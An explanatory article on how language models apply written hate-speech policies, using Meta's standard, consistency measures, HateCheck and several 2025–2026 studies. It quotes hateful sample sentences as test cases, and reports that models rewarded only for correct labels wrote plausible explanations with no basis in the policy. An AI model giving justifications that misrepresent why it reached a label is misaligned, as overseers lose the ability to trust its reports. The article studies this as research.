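# Applying hate-speech policies with language models, and labelling the statements of named politicians

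## How a written hate-speech rule becomes a label, and what "consistent" can mean

A hate-speech policy is a written rule that forbids certain attacks on people because of a trait such as their race, religion, sex or disability. Social media companies write these policies, and someone then has to decide whether each post breaks the rule. That decision is called the label. For years, human reviewers did this work, along with narrow software that learned from their decisions. Companies are now handing much of it to large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. According to a Financial Times report relayed by heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models have already replaced half of the human review requests at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta wants them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks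 for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Meta (2026) wrote in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that AI does not replace human judgment but "helps us apply it more consistently". "Consistently" can mean at least five things here, and a model can be consistent in one sense but not another.

### The parts of a policy

Meta's current *Hateful Conduct* standard defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", on the basis of protected characteristics. The ten characteristics are race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious illness. Age counts only alongside one of these. Meta mostly allows users to call Islam a stupid religion, because that attacks a belief, but it doesn't allow them to call Muslims stupid, because that attacks people.

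Meta sorts attacks into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the severe ones: comparing people to cockroaches, rats or bacteria, calling them sexual predators or violent criminals, hoping they die or fall ill, using slurs, and repeating certain stereotypes historically linked to violence. Tier 2 covers calls to exclude or segregate people, insults to their character or intelligence, expressions of disgust, and cursing aimed at them. Refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers are protected only from Tier 1 attacks, so the rule, read literally, prohibits "Mexicans are stupid" but not "migrants are stupid".

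Meta makes exceptions for users who repeat hateful words to condemn or report them, use a slur about themselves, write satire or criticise immigration policy. Most of these exceptions depend on the speaker's intention, and where the intention is unclear Meta "may remove" the post. Tier 1 also exempts statements about less than half of a group, and statements about groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes".

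One invented post reads, "The migrants this government keeps letting in are killers. Close the border." Migrants are a covered target and "killers" alleges violent crime, so Tier 1 may apply. "Close the border" is an opinion on policy, which is allowed by itself. The post breaks the rule if "the migrants this government keeps letting in" means migrants in general, but not if it means fewer than half of them. The second carve-out could also exempt the post, because it describes a group as having carried out violent crimes. Meta presumably has in mind groups defined by their crimes, such as convicted murderers, since otherwise the carve-out would exempt the very allegations the rule prohibits, but the wording doesn't make this explicit.

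### Three routes from the rule to a label

The public rule leaves the migrant post's label open, and human reviewers settle it using unpublished guidance. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes this guidance in its *Multiple Case Decision*. It tells reviewers to leave a post up when they cannot tell whether it targets more than half of a group, so the migrant post probably stays up. A majority of the Board wanted the opposite default, under which users would have to show that they mean only part of a group, for instance by writing "some". Under that default, the post would come down. Meta declined to take the recommendation further in its reply, *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*.

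Even the word "the" can matter. The Oversight Board's *New decision sets out nuanced approach to allow content criticizing state actions* suggests that the definite article in "the Americans commit crimes" could signal a claim about a whole people rather than their state. The migrant post also uses the definite article, but it has a clause that may narrow the group it refers to. Careful readers can still disagree after weighing these details, as they did over a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. Meta read one sentence as accusing some refugees of rape, the Board's majority read it as accusing refugees as a group, and a minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions.

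The second route is a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe in *Policy-as-Prompt* how a platform builds one. Experts turn the policy into guidelines, people label a large set of posts by those guidelines, and a training process adjusts the program's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The policy text never enters the program, so the result for the migrant post depends on how reviewers labelled similar posts. If they removed most of the training posts containing "migrants" and "killers", the classifier will probably flag this one, regardless of what the clause about half a group was meant to do. When the company changes its rule, the existing labels still reflect the old one, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling is often impractical. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, review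 evidence that such classifiers rely on hateful keywords and are much less accurate on data from a source they were not trained on.

The newest method does not use labelled examples. Someone gives a general language model the policy and the post, and asks for a label. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt. In their test, they instructed the model to act as a moderation assistant and answer with one category from a list that included each category's policy description. If a model is given Meta's public standard and the migrant post, it has the clause about half a group but not the unpublished tie-break, unless somebody adds it. It has to interpret "the migrants" using what it learned in training about how people use such phrases, and perhaps the idea of hate speech it learned there too. The advantage of this method is that a company can change its rule by editing a paragraph. The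 drawback is that a single prompt doesn't average out individual mistakes, as thousands of labelled examples tend to do.

Some approaches combine these routes. Girón and colleagues have a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether it has a protected target and whether it is hostile. A small decision tree, trained on labelled data, then turns the answers into a label, so an auditor can trace which answer was decisive. Meta combines the routes at the level of the organisation. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people write the policies and make the most complex decisions, and the company compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers before letting it act on real posts, which means the reviewers' reading of the rule remains the standard.

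### Five kinds of consistency

A tester can use the migrant post to distinguish the five. For each one, the tester changes only one thing and checks whether the label changes.

| Consistency across | What changes | Tried on the migrant post |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Nothing | Send the identical request ten times |
| Wordings | The phrasing or layout of the instructions | Turn the policy's paragraphs into bullet points |
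| Models | The model | Send the request to two companies' models |
| Targets | The group attacked | Replace "migrants" with "Muslims" |
| Speakers | The person named as the author | Put a senator's name above the post |

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it computes probabilities for the next word and normally draws from them at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is, and turning it to zero reduces the variation but does not always eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), which studied models grading answers to general questions, not hate speech, measured how often two small, older OpenAI models changed their verdicts across repeated runs. The rates were 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1, and fell to 2.8% and 7.9% at zero. The remaining variation probably comes from rounding differences and from how the provider's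 servers group requests together.

Consistency across targets, or measurement invariance, means applying the same concept in the same way to every group. Whether this produces the same label for each group depends on the policy. Under Meta's standard, "killers" is a Tier 1 attack on both migrants and Muslims, so the two labels should match. The labels should differ for "stupid", and a model that gave both groups the same label would misapply the rule. The policy also determines whether the speaker matters. In one narrow provision, on attacks against beliefs and institutions that could lead to imminent harm, Meta may consider whether the speaker is a public figure, and some platforms have had special rules for politicians. Where the policy doesn't mention the speaker, the speaker's name should not affect the label.

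### The measures, in small numbers

Suppose 20 of 100 posts break the policy. A model flags 16 of those 20, along with 8 of the 80 permitted posts. The 4 violating posts it missed are false negatives, a rate of 20% (4 of 20). The 8 permitted posts it flagged are false positives, a rate of 10% (8 of 80).

Plain accuracy is 88%, but a model that flagged nothing would score 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of post. Here it is (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. For the model that flags nothing, it is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, which is what you would expect from tossing a coin.

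Platforms often publish a different figure, precision, the share of flagged posts that broke a rule. In the example it is 16 out of 24, or 67%, although the false-positive rate is only 10%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision across all its policies at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. So about 9% of enforcement actions on Facebook were mistakes. Precision doesn't measure how many violating posts the company missed.

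Suppose someone rewords the prompt and runs the same 100 posts again. The model catches two violating posts it had missed and misses two it had caught. It also clears three permitted posts it had flagged and flags three it had cleared. Every figure above stays the same, but ten posts have changed label. The flip rate, which is the share of labels that change when something irrelevant changes, is 10%.

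The two versions agree on 90 posts, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. Each version flags 24 posts in 100. Two labellers who flagged 24% of posts at random would both flag a given post 5.8% of the time (0.24 × 0.24) and would both pass it 57.8% of the time (0.76 × 0.76), so they would agree on about 63.5% of posts without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the labellers cover:

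κ = (0.90 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) ≈ 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when violations are rare, as they are on real platforms. Two labellers who each flag 5% of posts at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. A variant called Fleiss' kappa handles three or more sets of labels.

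### Passing one test and failing another

The rewording example is artificial, but Palla and colleagues at Spotify found something close to it in an experiment. They had 2,115 requests for playlists, written by users and labelled by moderators, and asked GPT-4o-mini to sort them by policy category, including hate. One version of the policy text had altered punctuation and another had tighter phrasing. Average accuracy was 0.7890 with one and 0.7897 with the other, a difference well within noise. Yet the two versions led the model to label some requests differently and to do better or worse on different categories, which a team watching only the average would have missed. The experiment tested one small model from 2024, mostly on material that was not hate speech, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

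*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's labels depend on the design of the task. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, three times per design, with the same definition of hate speech throughout. The designs differed in whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together or separately and in which order, whether it saw tweets singly or six at a time, and whether it also had to report its confidence. All of these choices are defensible. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design, 0.76 between designs with the same model, and 0.54 against the majority label of human annotators. For all seven models, agreement was highest between runs, lower between designs and lowest with the human label. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also erratic from run to run.

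The share of the same 3,000 tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the task design. Averaged over designs, GPT-5.4 flagged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. There is no standard correction for design, because showing tweets in batches of six raised the hate-speech share for three models and lowered it for four. When Reiter and colleagues counted the choice of model and design as sources of uncertainty, the margin of error on the hate-speech share was plus or minus 17.7 percentage points, more than ten times what the sample size alone would imply. Human labellers were also sensitive to design, but less so. Across five versions of a human labelling task on the same tweets, the share flagged had a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, compared with between 5 and 6 for the models.

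Low agreement with the human majority doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because people disagree with each other about these labels. But a model can also have a high kappa across runs and still be wrong. For example, a program that answers "does not violate" to every post has a flip rate of zero on all five tests and misses every violation.

A less contrived case reached the Oversight Board in 2026. In April a Facebook user in Ukraine posted a commentary in Russian that mocked public anger at African migrants and blamed bad economic policy for driving Ukrainians abroad, "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". The Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026) recounts that Meta's automated systems removed the post under the ban on dehumanising comparisons, which mentions cockroaches. Automated systems also reviewed the user's appeal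 and upheld the removal, and no human looked at the post at either stage. When the Board raised the case, Meta's experts called the removal an error because the phrase described what some Ukrainians were doing, not what Ukrainians are like. The two automated decisions were therefore consistent, but both were wrong by Meta's own reading. An appeal reviewed by a similar system may test little more than whether that system is consistent with itself.

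### HateCheck

To check whether labels are right for every group, a researcher needs texts whose correct label is not in serious doubt. The set most often used is HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Each of its 29 tests checks one thing a system should be able to do. Eighteen contain hateful statements of a particular type, such as threats, slurs, or hate with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless statements that look similar to hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants", or a post that quotes an insult to denounce it.

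Most cases come from templates with a slot for the group, so "I hate [group]" appears in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This makes the suite useful for testing consistency across targets. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 original cases. Röttger and colleagues dropped the 22 cases where fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728.

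Of these, 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not, so a program that flags everything scores 69% on plain accuracy. Later studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on non-hateful ones. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that Röttger and colleagues tested in December 2020, scored 76.6% on plain accuracy. It flagged 89.5% of the hateful cases but cleared only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 69%. On sentences like "No [group] deserves to die", it was right 3.8% of the time. One trained classifier in the same study correctly labelled about 70% of the template cases for most groups but 35% for women.

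Current language models do far better overall. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four of them on the suite in September 2026, and all four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. One of the four, Hy4 Preview, would have passed validation by the usual standard, even though it missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups.

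Röttger and colleagues spelled out HateCheck's limits. Its cases are in English, average nine words, and have no surrounding conversation. A good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent. The cases have also been public for years, so newer models may well have been trained on them. The researchers left out cases without a clear answer, such as humour, so they would have excluded a sentence like the one about the migrants this government keeps letting in.

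The labels also follow HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which differs from Meta's. HateCheck labels the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as hateful. Hy4 passed it as legitimate comment on immigration policy, which Wang and Song count as a miss. Meta's standard treats denying people political participation as a Tier 2 attack but protects immigrants only from Tier 1 attacks, so a reviewer applying it would leave the sentence up.

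## The case that a model can apply a written policy consistently

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE* that frontline reviewers at large platforms mostly have no discretion, because the platform wants a post to get the same label whoever reviews it. Its policy team therefore writes them rules that are as clear-cut as possible. A language model seems well suited to applying a detailed text literally, thousands of times a day.

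A company can give a model the same policy text with every post, and the model does not get tired or drift towards its own interpretation of the rule. Training expert reviewers typically takes a couple of months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* by Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025). When a rule changes, reviewers have to learn the new version, whereas a model applies it from the next request. The company can also test new wording on existing posts to see which labels change before users are affected. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this kind of trial.

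A model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless someone adds it, which helps anyone who suspects bias. A tester can send it two versions of a post that differ in one word, whereas a human reviewer who has just judged a post can't forget it and judge it afresh with a different name on top. Even if models turned out to be no more consistent than people, their inconsistencies would be easier to find. Models also make few mistakes on clear-cut statements, as Wang and Song's HateCheck results showed.

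### From policy text to a probability

In policy-as-prompt, a program joins three pieces of text into one input. The instruction tells the model what to do, for instance "Decide whether this post breaks the policy. Answer yes or no." The policy follows, and then the content, such as the migrant post. From this input the model computes a probability for each possible label y:

P(y | instruction, policy, content)

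The vertical bar means "given". Changing any of the three pieces can move the probability, and the method works only if changing the policy moves it in the right direction. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two hate-speech policies that illustrate this. The permissive one removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people, and allows merely crude or offensive content. The restrictive one removes anything that could be disrespectful to any group, and includes the instruction "When in doubt, remove." The migrant post calls people killers but doesn't compare them to animals or things, so it should probably stay up under the permissive policy, but it should come down under the restrictive one.

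Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) spell out the arithmetic in *Shieldstral*, their paper on a small moderation model built on Mistral's Ministral-3B. The model gives every possible next word a raw score, z. Their program keeps only the scores for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If "yes" scores 1.2 and "no" scores 0.4, s is about 0.69. The program then compares s with a threshold, so it would label the post a violation at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Liu and colleagues use labelled posts to choose a threshold that gives the precision they want. The policy doesn't specify a threshold, so two companies with the same model and policy could still label the migrant post differently.

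Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which complicates this. The reasoning has usually determined the label before the model gives it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline post. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model reason several times from scratch and average the resulting probabilities. If six of ten attempts end in a confident "violates" and four in an equally confident "does not violate", the average is about 0.6, which better reflects the model's uncertainty. On their tasks the benefit levelled off at around four attempts. They also tried asking for a first label, then answers to some sub-questions, then a final label. On one task this raised the share of violations the model could catch at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

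The "content" can include more than the post. The example prompt in the Meta paper has slots for the account's username, biography, country and follower count. A model given a prompt like this has information about the speaker whether or not the policy makes the speaker relevant.

### What changes inside a company

Palla and colleagues argue that policy-as-prompt mixes the work of policy experts and engineers, which the classifier approach kept largely separate. A policy author now needs to know how a model responds to headings, examples and length. An engineer who tidies up a prompt may change what the company enforces, perhaps without any training in policy. Palla and colleagues expect companies to need people who can do both, and suggest the job title "AI policy translators".

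Palla and colleagues' experiment with playlist requests shows that an engineer's edits to a policy can change a model's accuracy. The version with sections and bullet points had the highest accuracy of those they tried, and the wordiest had the lowest. Adding facts and examples to the policy raised average accuracy, but by different amounts in different categories. They recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of each change to the prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers keep a history of their code. They admit that it's hard to decide which edits to record, because even a changed comma might matter but recording every one would be a burden.

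### Teaching a model to follow the text it gets

A general model was trained on a great deal of discussion of hate speech, and it may answer from that instead of from the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to correct this with further training. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, then made four stricter or looser variants of each. For some kinds of harm, they also made small edits, such as removing one group from the protected list. The same post could therefore violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so a model can't get these examples right by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

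They measured the result with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of violating posts that a model catches) and is high only if both are high. The example in the previous section, with 67% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of 73%. Their model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. It scored 91% on hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The two tied at 84% on Ethos, a dataset from other researchers.

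These results cover only part of the problem. To get clean training data, the team used only policies that produced almost the same labels in two phrasings, and left out criteria that require guessing what an author intended. Most of the exceptions in Meta's standard depend on that intent. A tool built on GPT-4 also produced the reference labels, and people checked mainly the posts whose labels differed between two phrasings of a policy. If the tool made the same mistake under both phrasings, the mistake probably stayed in the reference labels.

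OpenAI released a pair of models for the same purpose in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a policy that the user writes and the content to judge, and its output includes its reasoning. The models are an open version of an internal tool, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers a test in which the model applied several policies to each text at once and had to get all of them right. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the same model before the extra training and 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking. These figures look low partly because the test is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would pass on only 47% of texts. But a company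 that puts its whole rulebook into one prompt faces something like this test.

Liu and colleagues also used rewards in the Meta experiments, training models with reinforcement learning on three unnamed moderation tasks from Meta's products. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. On one task, training raised the accuracy of a single answer from 72% to 82%, and that of a majority vote over 32 answers from 77% to 83%. About half of the improvement in single-answer accuracy therefore came from removing random variation between runs. This helps consistency, because a company that can afford only one answer per post now gets nearly the accuracy of a vote over 32.

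The training also needed few examples. The researchers selected 61 posts on which an untrained model gave conflicting answers. Training on those posts alone produced an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677. A policy team could label 61 posts in a day or two, so a rule change need not require months of new annotation.

Newer models take the same approach. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a model that draws its possible categories from whichever policy is active. Shieldstral was trained on about 54 million examples with randomly varied phrasing, so that an operator's choice of words would matter less. On categories its developers held out of training, it scored an F1 of 91.3%, close to the 94.1% of OpenAI's smaller safeguard model, which is nearly seven times its size.

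Shieldstral did much worse when other researchers tested it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave it the policy of the social network Bluesky and 1,000 random posts from the site. Human annotators had found 2.7% of the posts to be violations. Shieldstral flagged 34%, and 93% of its flags were wrong. A general-purpose Mistral model with the same policy flagged about 10%. One likely reason is that Shieldstral was trained on short questions such as "Does this content promote violence?", while Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long. The developers of Shieldstral had also tested it on roughly equal numbers of violations and non-violations, and a tendency to over-flag makes a much larger share of flags wrong when violations are rare.

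### Written instructions against worked examples

The Bluesky experiment mainly tested whether a company should give a model the rules or show it past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 posts with text and images. Two of the researchers labelled each post, and a third settled disagreements. In the instruction condition, a model got descriptions of the labels, the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules, or some combination of these. In the example condition, it got ten past moderation decisions for each label and ten safe posts.

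On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's existing system scored 0.22 because it caught only 12% of the violations, though it had no false positives. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts (2.7%) were violations, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful, but the gap to 0.22 is large. The two methods differed more in speed than in accuracy. One of the models, Gemma 4, was about six and a half times slower with examples than with the full policy. The choice of examples also mattered a lot. Typical cases of each violation worked best, while the past cases most similar to the post under review led models to flag too much.

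Changing how much of the policy models were given left 95 to 96% of their labels the same, but detailed rules roughly halved the number of random posts they flagged. Violations are rare, so changing a few labels in a hundred can double or halve the number of posts a platform takes down. Reporting only the share of unchanged labels hides this effect.

These results are weaker evidence about hate speech than about moderation in general. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took detailed rules from Hive, the outside service that automates the site's labels for sexual content, graphic media and self-harm. But human moderators assign the labels closest to hate speech, which are "intolerance", "rude" and "threat". Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed in two main ways, one of which was that Gemma labelled posts rude when Qwen labelled them safe. Gemma tended to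 cite the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions to it. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, they agreed with each other in only 40% of these cases.

### Voting by similar past cases

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. CaseLaw chooses a label by comparing a post with labelled cases, rather than putting examples into a prompt and having a language model choose. A model first turns the post into a structured summary that keeps the riskiest phrases word for word. A second program converts the summary into a list of numbers and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. The post gets the most common label among those that are similar enough to it. If none is similar enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, the company relabels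 the affected cases without changing the models or prompts.

The researchers tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy revision with new exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of them. After the revision, CaseLaw's average precision fell slightly, from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. For a model fine-tuned on labelled posts, precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% and recall from 76.6% to 65.6%. CaseLaw's precision and recall did not vary over five repeated runs. This consistency depended on the summarising model, which the researchers had trained for the purpose on 100,000 posts. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the summaries instead, the five closest cases changed between runs for 11.6% of the safe posts.

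In this comparison, a Qwen 3.5 model that had the policy in its prompt, but no examples, averaged only about 50% on precision and recall under the original policy and about 46% under the revised one. Guessing among four levels would give around 25%, so the policy text helped, but plain policy-as-prompt was still too inaccurate to use on a platform. A larger model might have done better. Antagonism between the sexes, much of it implied or sarcastic, is also harder to judge than the plain statements in HateCheck.

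CaseLaw is called "training-free", but moderators still had to relabel about 8,000 cases in its library, if the changed labels were spread evenly. Palla and colleagues had counted relabelling among the things that companies often can't manage. As with an ordinary classifier, the policy text affects the labels only through the people who revise the cases. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can be consistent with past decisions, but not that it can apply a written policy. Lu and colleagues accept that the results depend on how accurate, balanced and up to date the library is. They also warn that a cluster of nearly identical cases with the same labelling error can outweigh all the others.

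### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which specify in advance the facts that decide a case ("no driving above 50 km/h"), from standards, which require a judgement ("drive with reasonable care"). Rules are easier to apply consistently, but standards are easier to apply sensibly to cases nobody foresaw.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. A passenger is terribly injured in a car accident, and the judge decides whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the damages. Kansas capped part of the damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, where the rule was to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where the standard favoured whichever state had the "most significant relationship"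 with the dispute, which the designers took to mean the state where both parties lived. The designers also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, for example a paramedic or a drug dealer.

The judges followed the law, defined this way, in 52% of cases, and did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions of the case. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50%. None of the models favoured the sympathetic party. This suggests that a speaker's identity might not affect a label, although a fictional paramedic is very different from a famous politician.

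Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were simply wrong. The South Dakota standard lists several considerations and arguably allows more than one answer, but the experiment counted only one as correct. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%. Some may have used the standard's flexibility to reach a result they thought was just. GPT-5's perfect score on the standard therefore shows that it chose the same reading every time, but not whether that is the right way to apply a standard.

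Meta's hate-speech policy contains both kinds of provision, and some that look like one and work like the other.

| Part of Meta's policy | Kind | What the labeller has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The list of ten protected characteristics | Rule | Is the target on the list? |
| Migrants protected only from Tier 1 attacks | Rule | Which tier does the attack belong to? |
| Ban on comparing people to cockroaches | Rule, with some interpretation | Does the comparison describe people or what they are doing? |
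| Exemption for statements about less than half of a group | Rule in form, judgement in practice | How many people does the speaker mean? |
| Exceptions for satire and for condemning hate | Standard | What did the speaker intend? |

The case for models is strongest in the first two rows. In the later rows, a policy team can try to turn judgement into rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a ban on "offensive content about protected groups", which makes a model rely on general ideas of offensiveness, with a ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the groups. OpenAI advises users to define key terms, give examples on both sides of the line, avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and say which policy wins when two conflict. Meta's unpublished tie-break does this for the migrant post, and including it in the prompt gives a model an instruction to follow where it would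 otherwise have to guess.

### What the view concedes

Palla and colleagues worry that rewriting everything as rules will lead policy teams to prefer whatever a model can process, and to replace context-dependent rules with cruder ones that are easier to enforce. Policies may also have to be shortened. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's policies as a whole, while OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) for a policy, although its models can handle much more. Whoever shortens a policy to that length has to decide which exceptions to leave out.

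OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguard models, which read the written policy, can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels. The safeguard models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content they check. If a small classifier misses a violating post, the safeguard model never checks that post against the policy, however consistently it applies the policy to others.

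The reasoning these models produce is weaker evidence that they applied the policy than it appears, because an explanation that cites the right clause may not be the reason for the label. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct labels, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that had first learned from worked examples kept their format, but increasingly produced plausible arguments for the expected label that had no basis in the policy. Extra rewards for length and well-grounded reasoning helped, and raised one model's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. OpenAI also warns that its models' reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given.

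The most serious objection is that a model can be given a rule and still not apply it. Some models fail to follow a definition of hate speech that a user supplies, and the legal experiment shows the same failure clearly. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it followed the South Dakota standard in every run and the Wyoming rule in none, so it was consistent but applied the wrong law in half the cases. Posner and Saran suspect that it simply favoured the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's own law required.

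## The case that a model applies its own idea of hate speech

GPT-4.1 favoured the same law whichever rule the court had to follow, and some researchers suspect that models treat hate-speech policies similarly. In training, a model learns from millions of documents that define, discuss or contain hate speech, and from people's ratings of its answers. It therefore has a concept of hate speech before any company gives it a policy, and on this view the policy only shifts that concept slightly.

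Meta's standard, read literally, allows the sentence "Migrants are stupid", so a model that follows the text should leave it up. Many common definitions of hate speech would cover it, so a model that follows its own idea of hate speech would probably flag it. The policy and the model's own idea agree on "Muslims are stupid", so a correct label there doesn't show which one the model applied. A model could therefore do very well on clear cases like those in HateCheck while ignoring the policy.

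### How close the model's concept is to the policy

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. It used five main datasets of online comments, each labelled by humans under a different definition. In one, a set of tweets, hate speech has to target a group for something like race or religion, while in another, a set of gaming messages, insulting another player is enough to count as toxic. Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset, first with a prompt that gave only the name of the concept and then with various additions to the prompt.

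They also asked each model to describe the concept in its own words. A sentence encoder, which is a program that converts a passage into a list of numbers, then processed both this description and the dataset's definition. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If u is the list for the model's description and v the list for the definition, their similarity is

DSF = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

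The score, which Casanova and colleagues call Definition-Specific Familiarity, is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. They averaged it over six encoders so that the result wouldn't depend on the quirks of any one.

Adding a sixth dataset gave 54 pairs of a model and a dataset, across which the correlation between DSF and accuracy was +0.74. Much of that arose because some datasets are harder than others. A partial correlation removes the differences between datasets, and so shows whether models whose own concept is closer to the definition are also more accurate on the same dataset. It was +0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.15 to +0.62. Its square is 0.17, so DSF accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy. Having memorised the dataset's texts did not help, as three measures of memorisation had slightly negative partial correlations with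 accuracy.

This fits the idea that models apply their own concept, but it doesn't prove it. A more capable model might both write a better description and label more accurately, and controlling for the dataset doesn't rule that out. A model's description of its concept may also differ from the concept it applies.

### What added instructions repair and break

If a policy could replace the internal concept, adding it to the prompt should correct most of the errors a model makes without it. Two measures test this. The rescue rate is the share of initially wrong labels that become right when the prompt includes more information. The corruption rate is the share of initially right labels that become wrong. In this invented example, a model labels 100 posts without a definition and then again with one:

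| Label without the definition | Right with it | Wrong with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The rescue rate is 7/20, or 35%, and the corruption rate is 5/80, or about 6%. Accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%, although 12 labels changed.

In the experiment, added instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of first errors. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B, and larger models were not reliably easier to correct. The 34.8% appears to include prompts with deliberately wrong definitions, which might make it too low, but the published averages suggest that the right definition does no better by itself. Adding the right definition changed 11.3% of labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Because there are only two possible labels, every change either fixes an error or creates one, so the definition must have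 fixed about 6.5 labels in every 100 and broken about 4.8. It therefore fixed roughly 33% of the wrong labels (the rescue rate) and broke 6% of the right ones (the corruption rate), much like in the invented table.

Confident errors were the hardest to correct. The models gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each label. Prompting corrected 51.8% of errors with a score between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those above 90. The researchers also tried correcting six of the models in stages, first with a few examples, then with the definition, then with a request to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of errors, and 8.5% of the confident ones. The input at each stage included the model's earlier answers, which may have made it more likely to repeat them.

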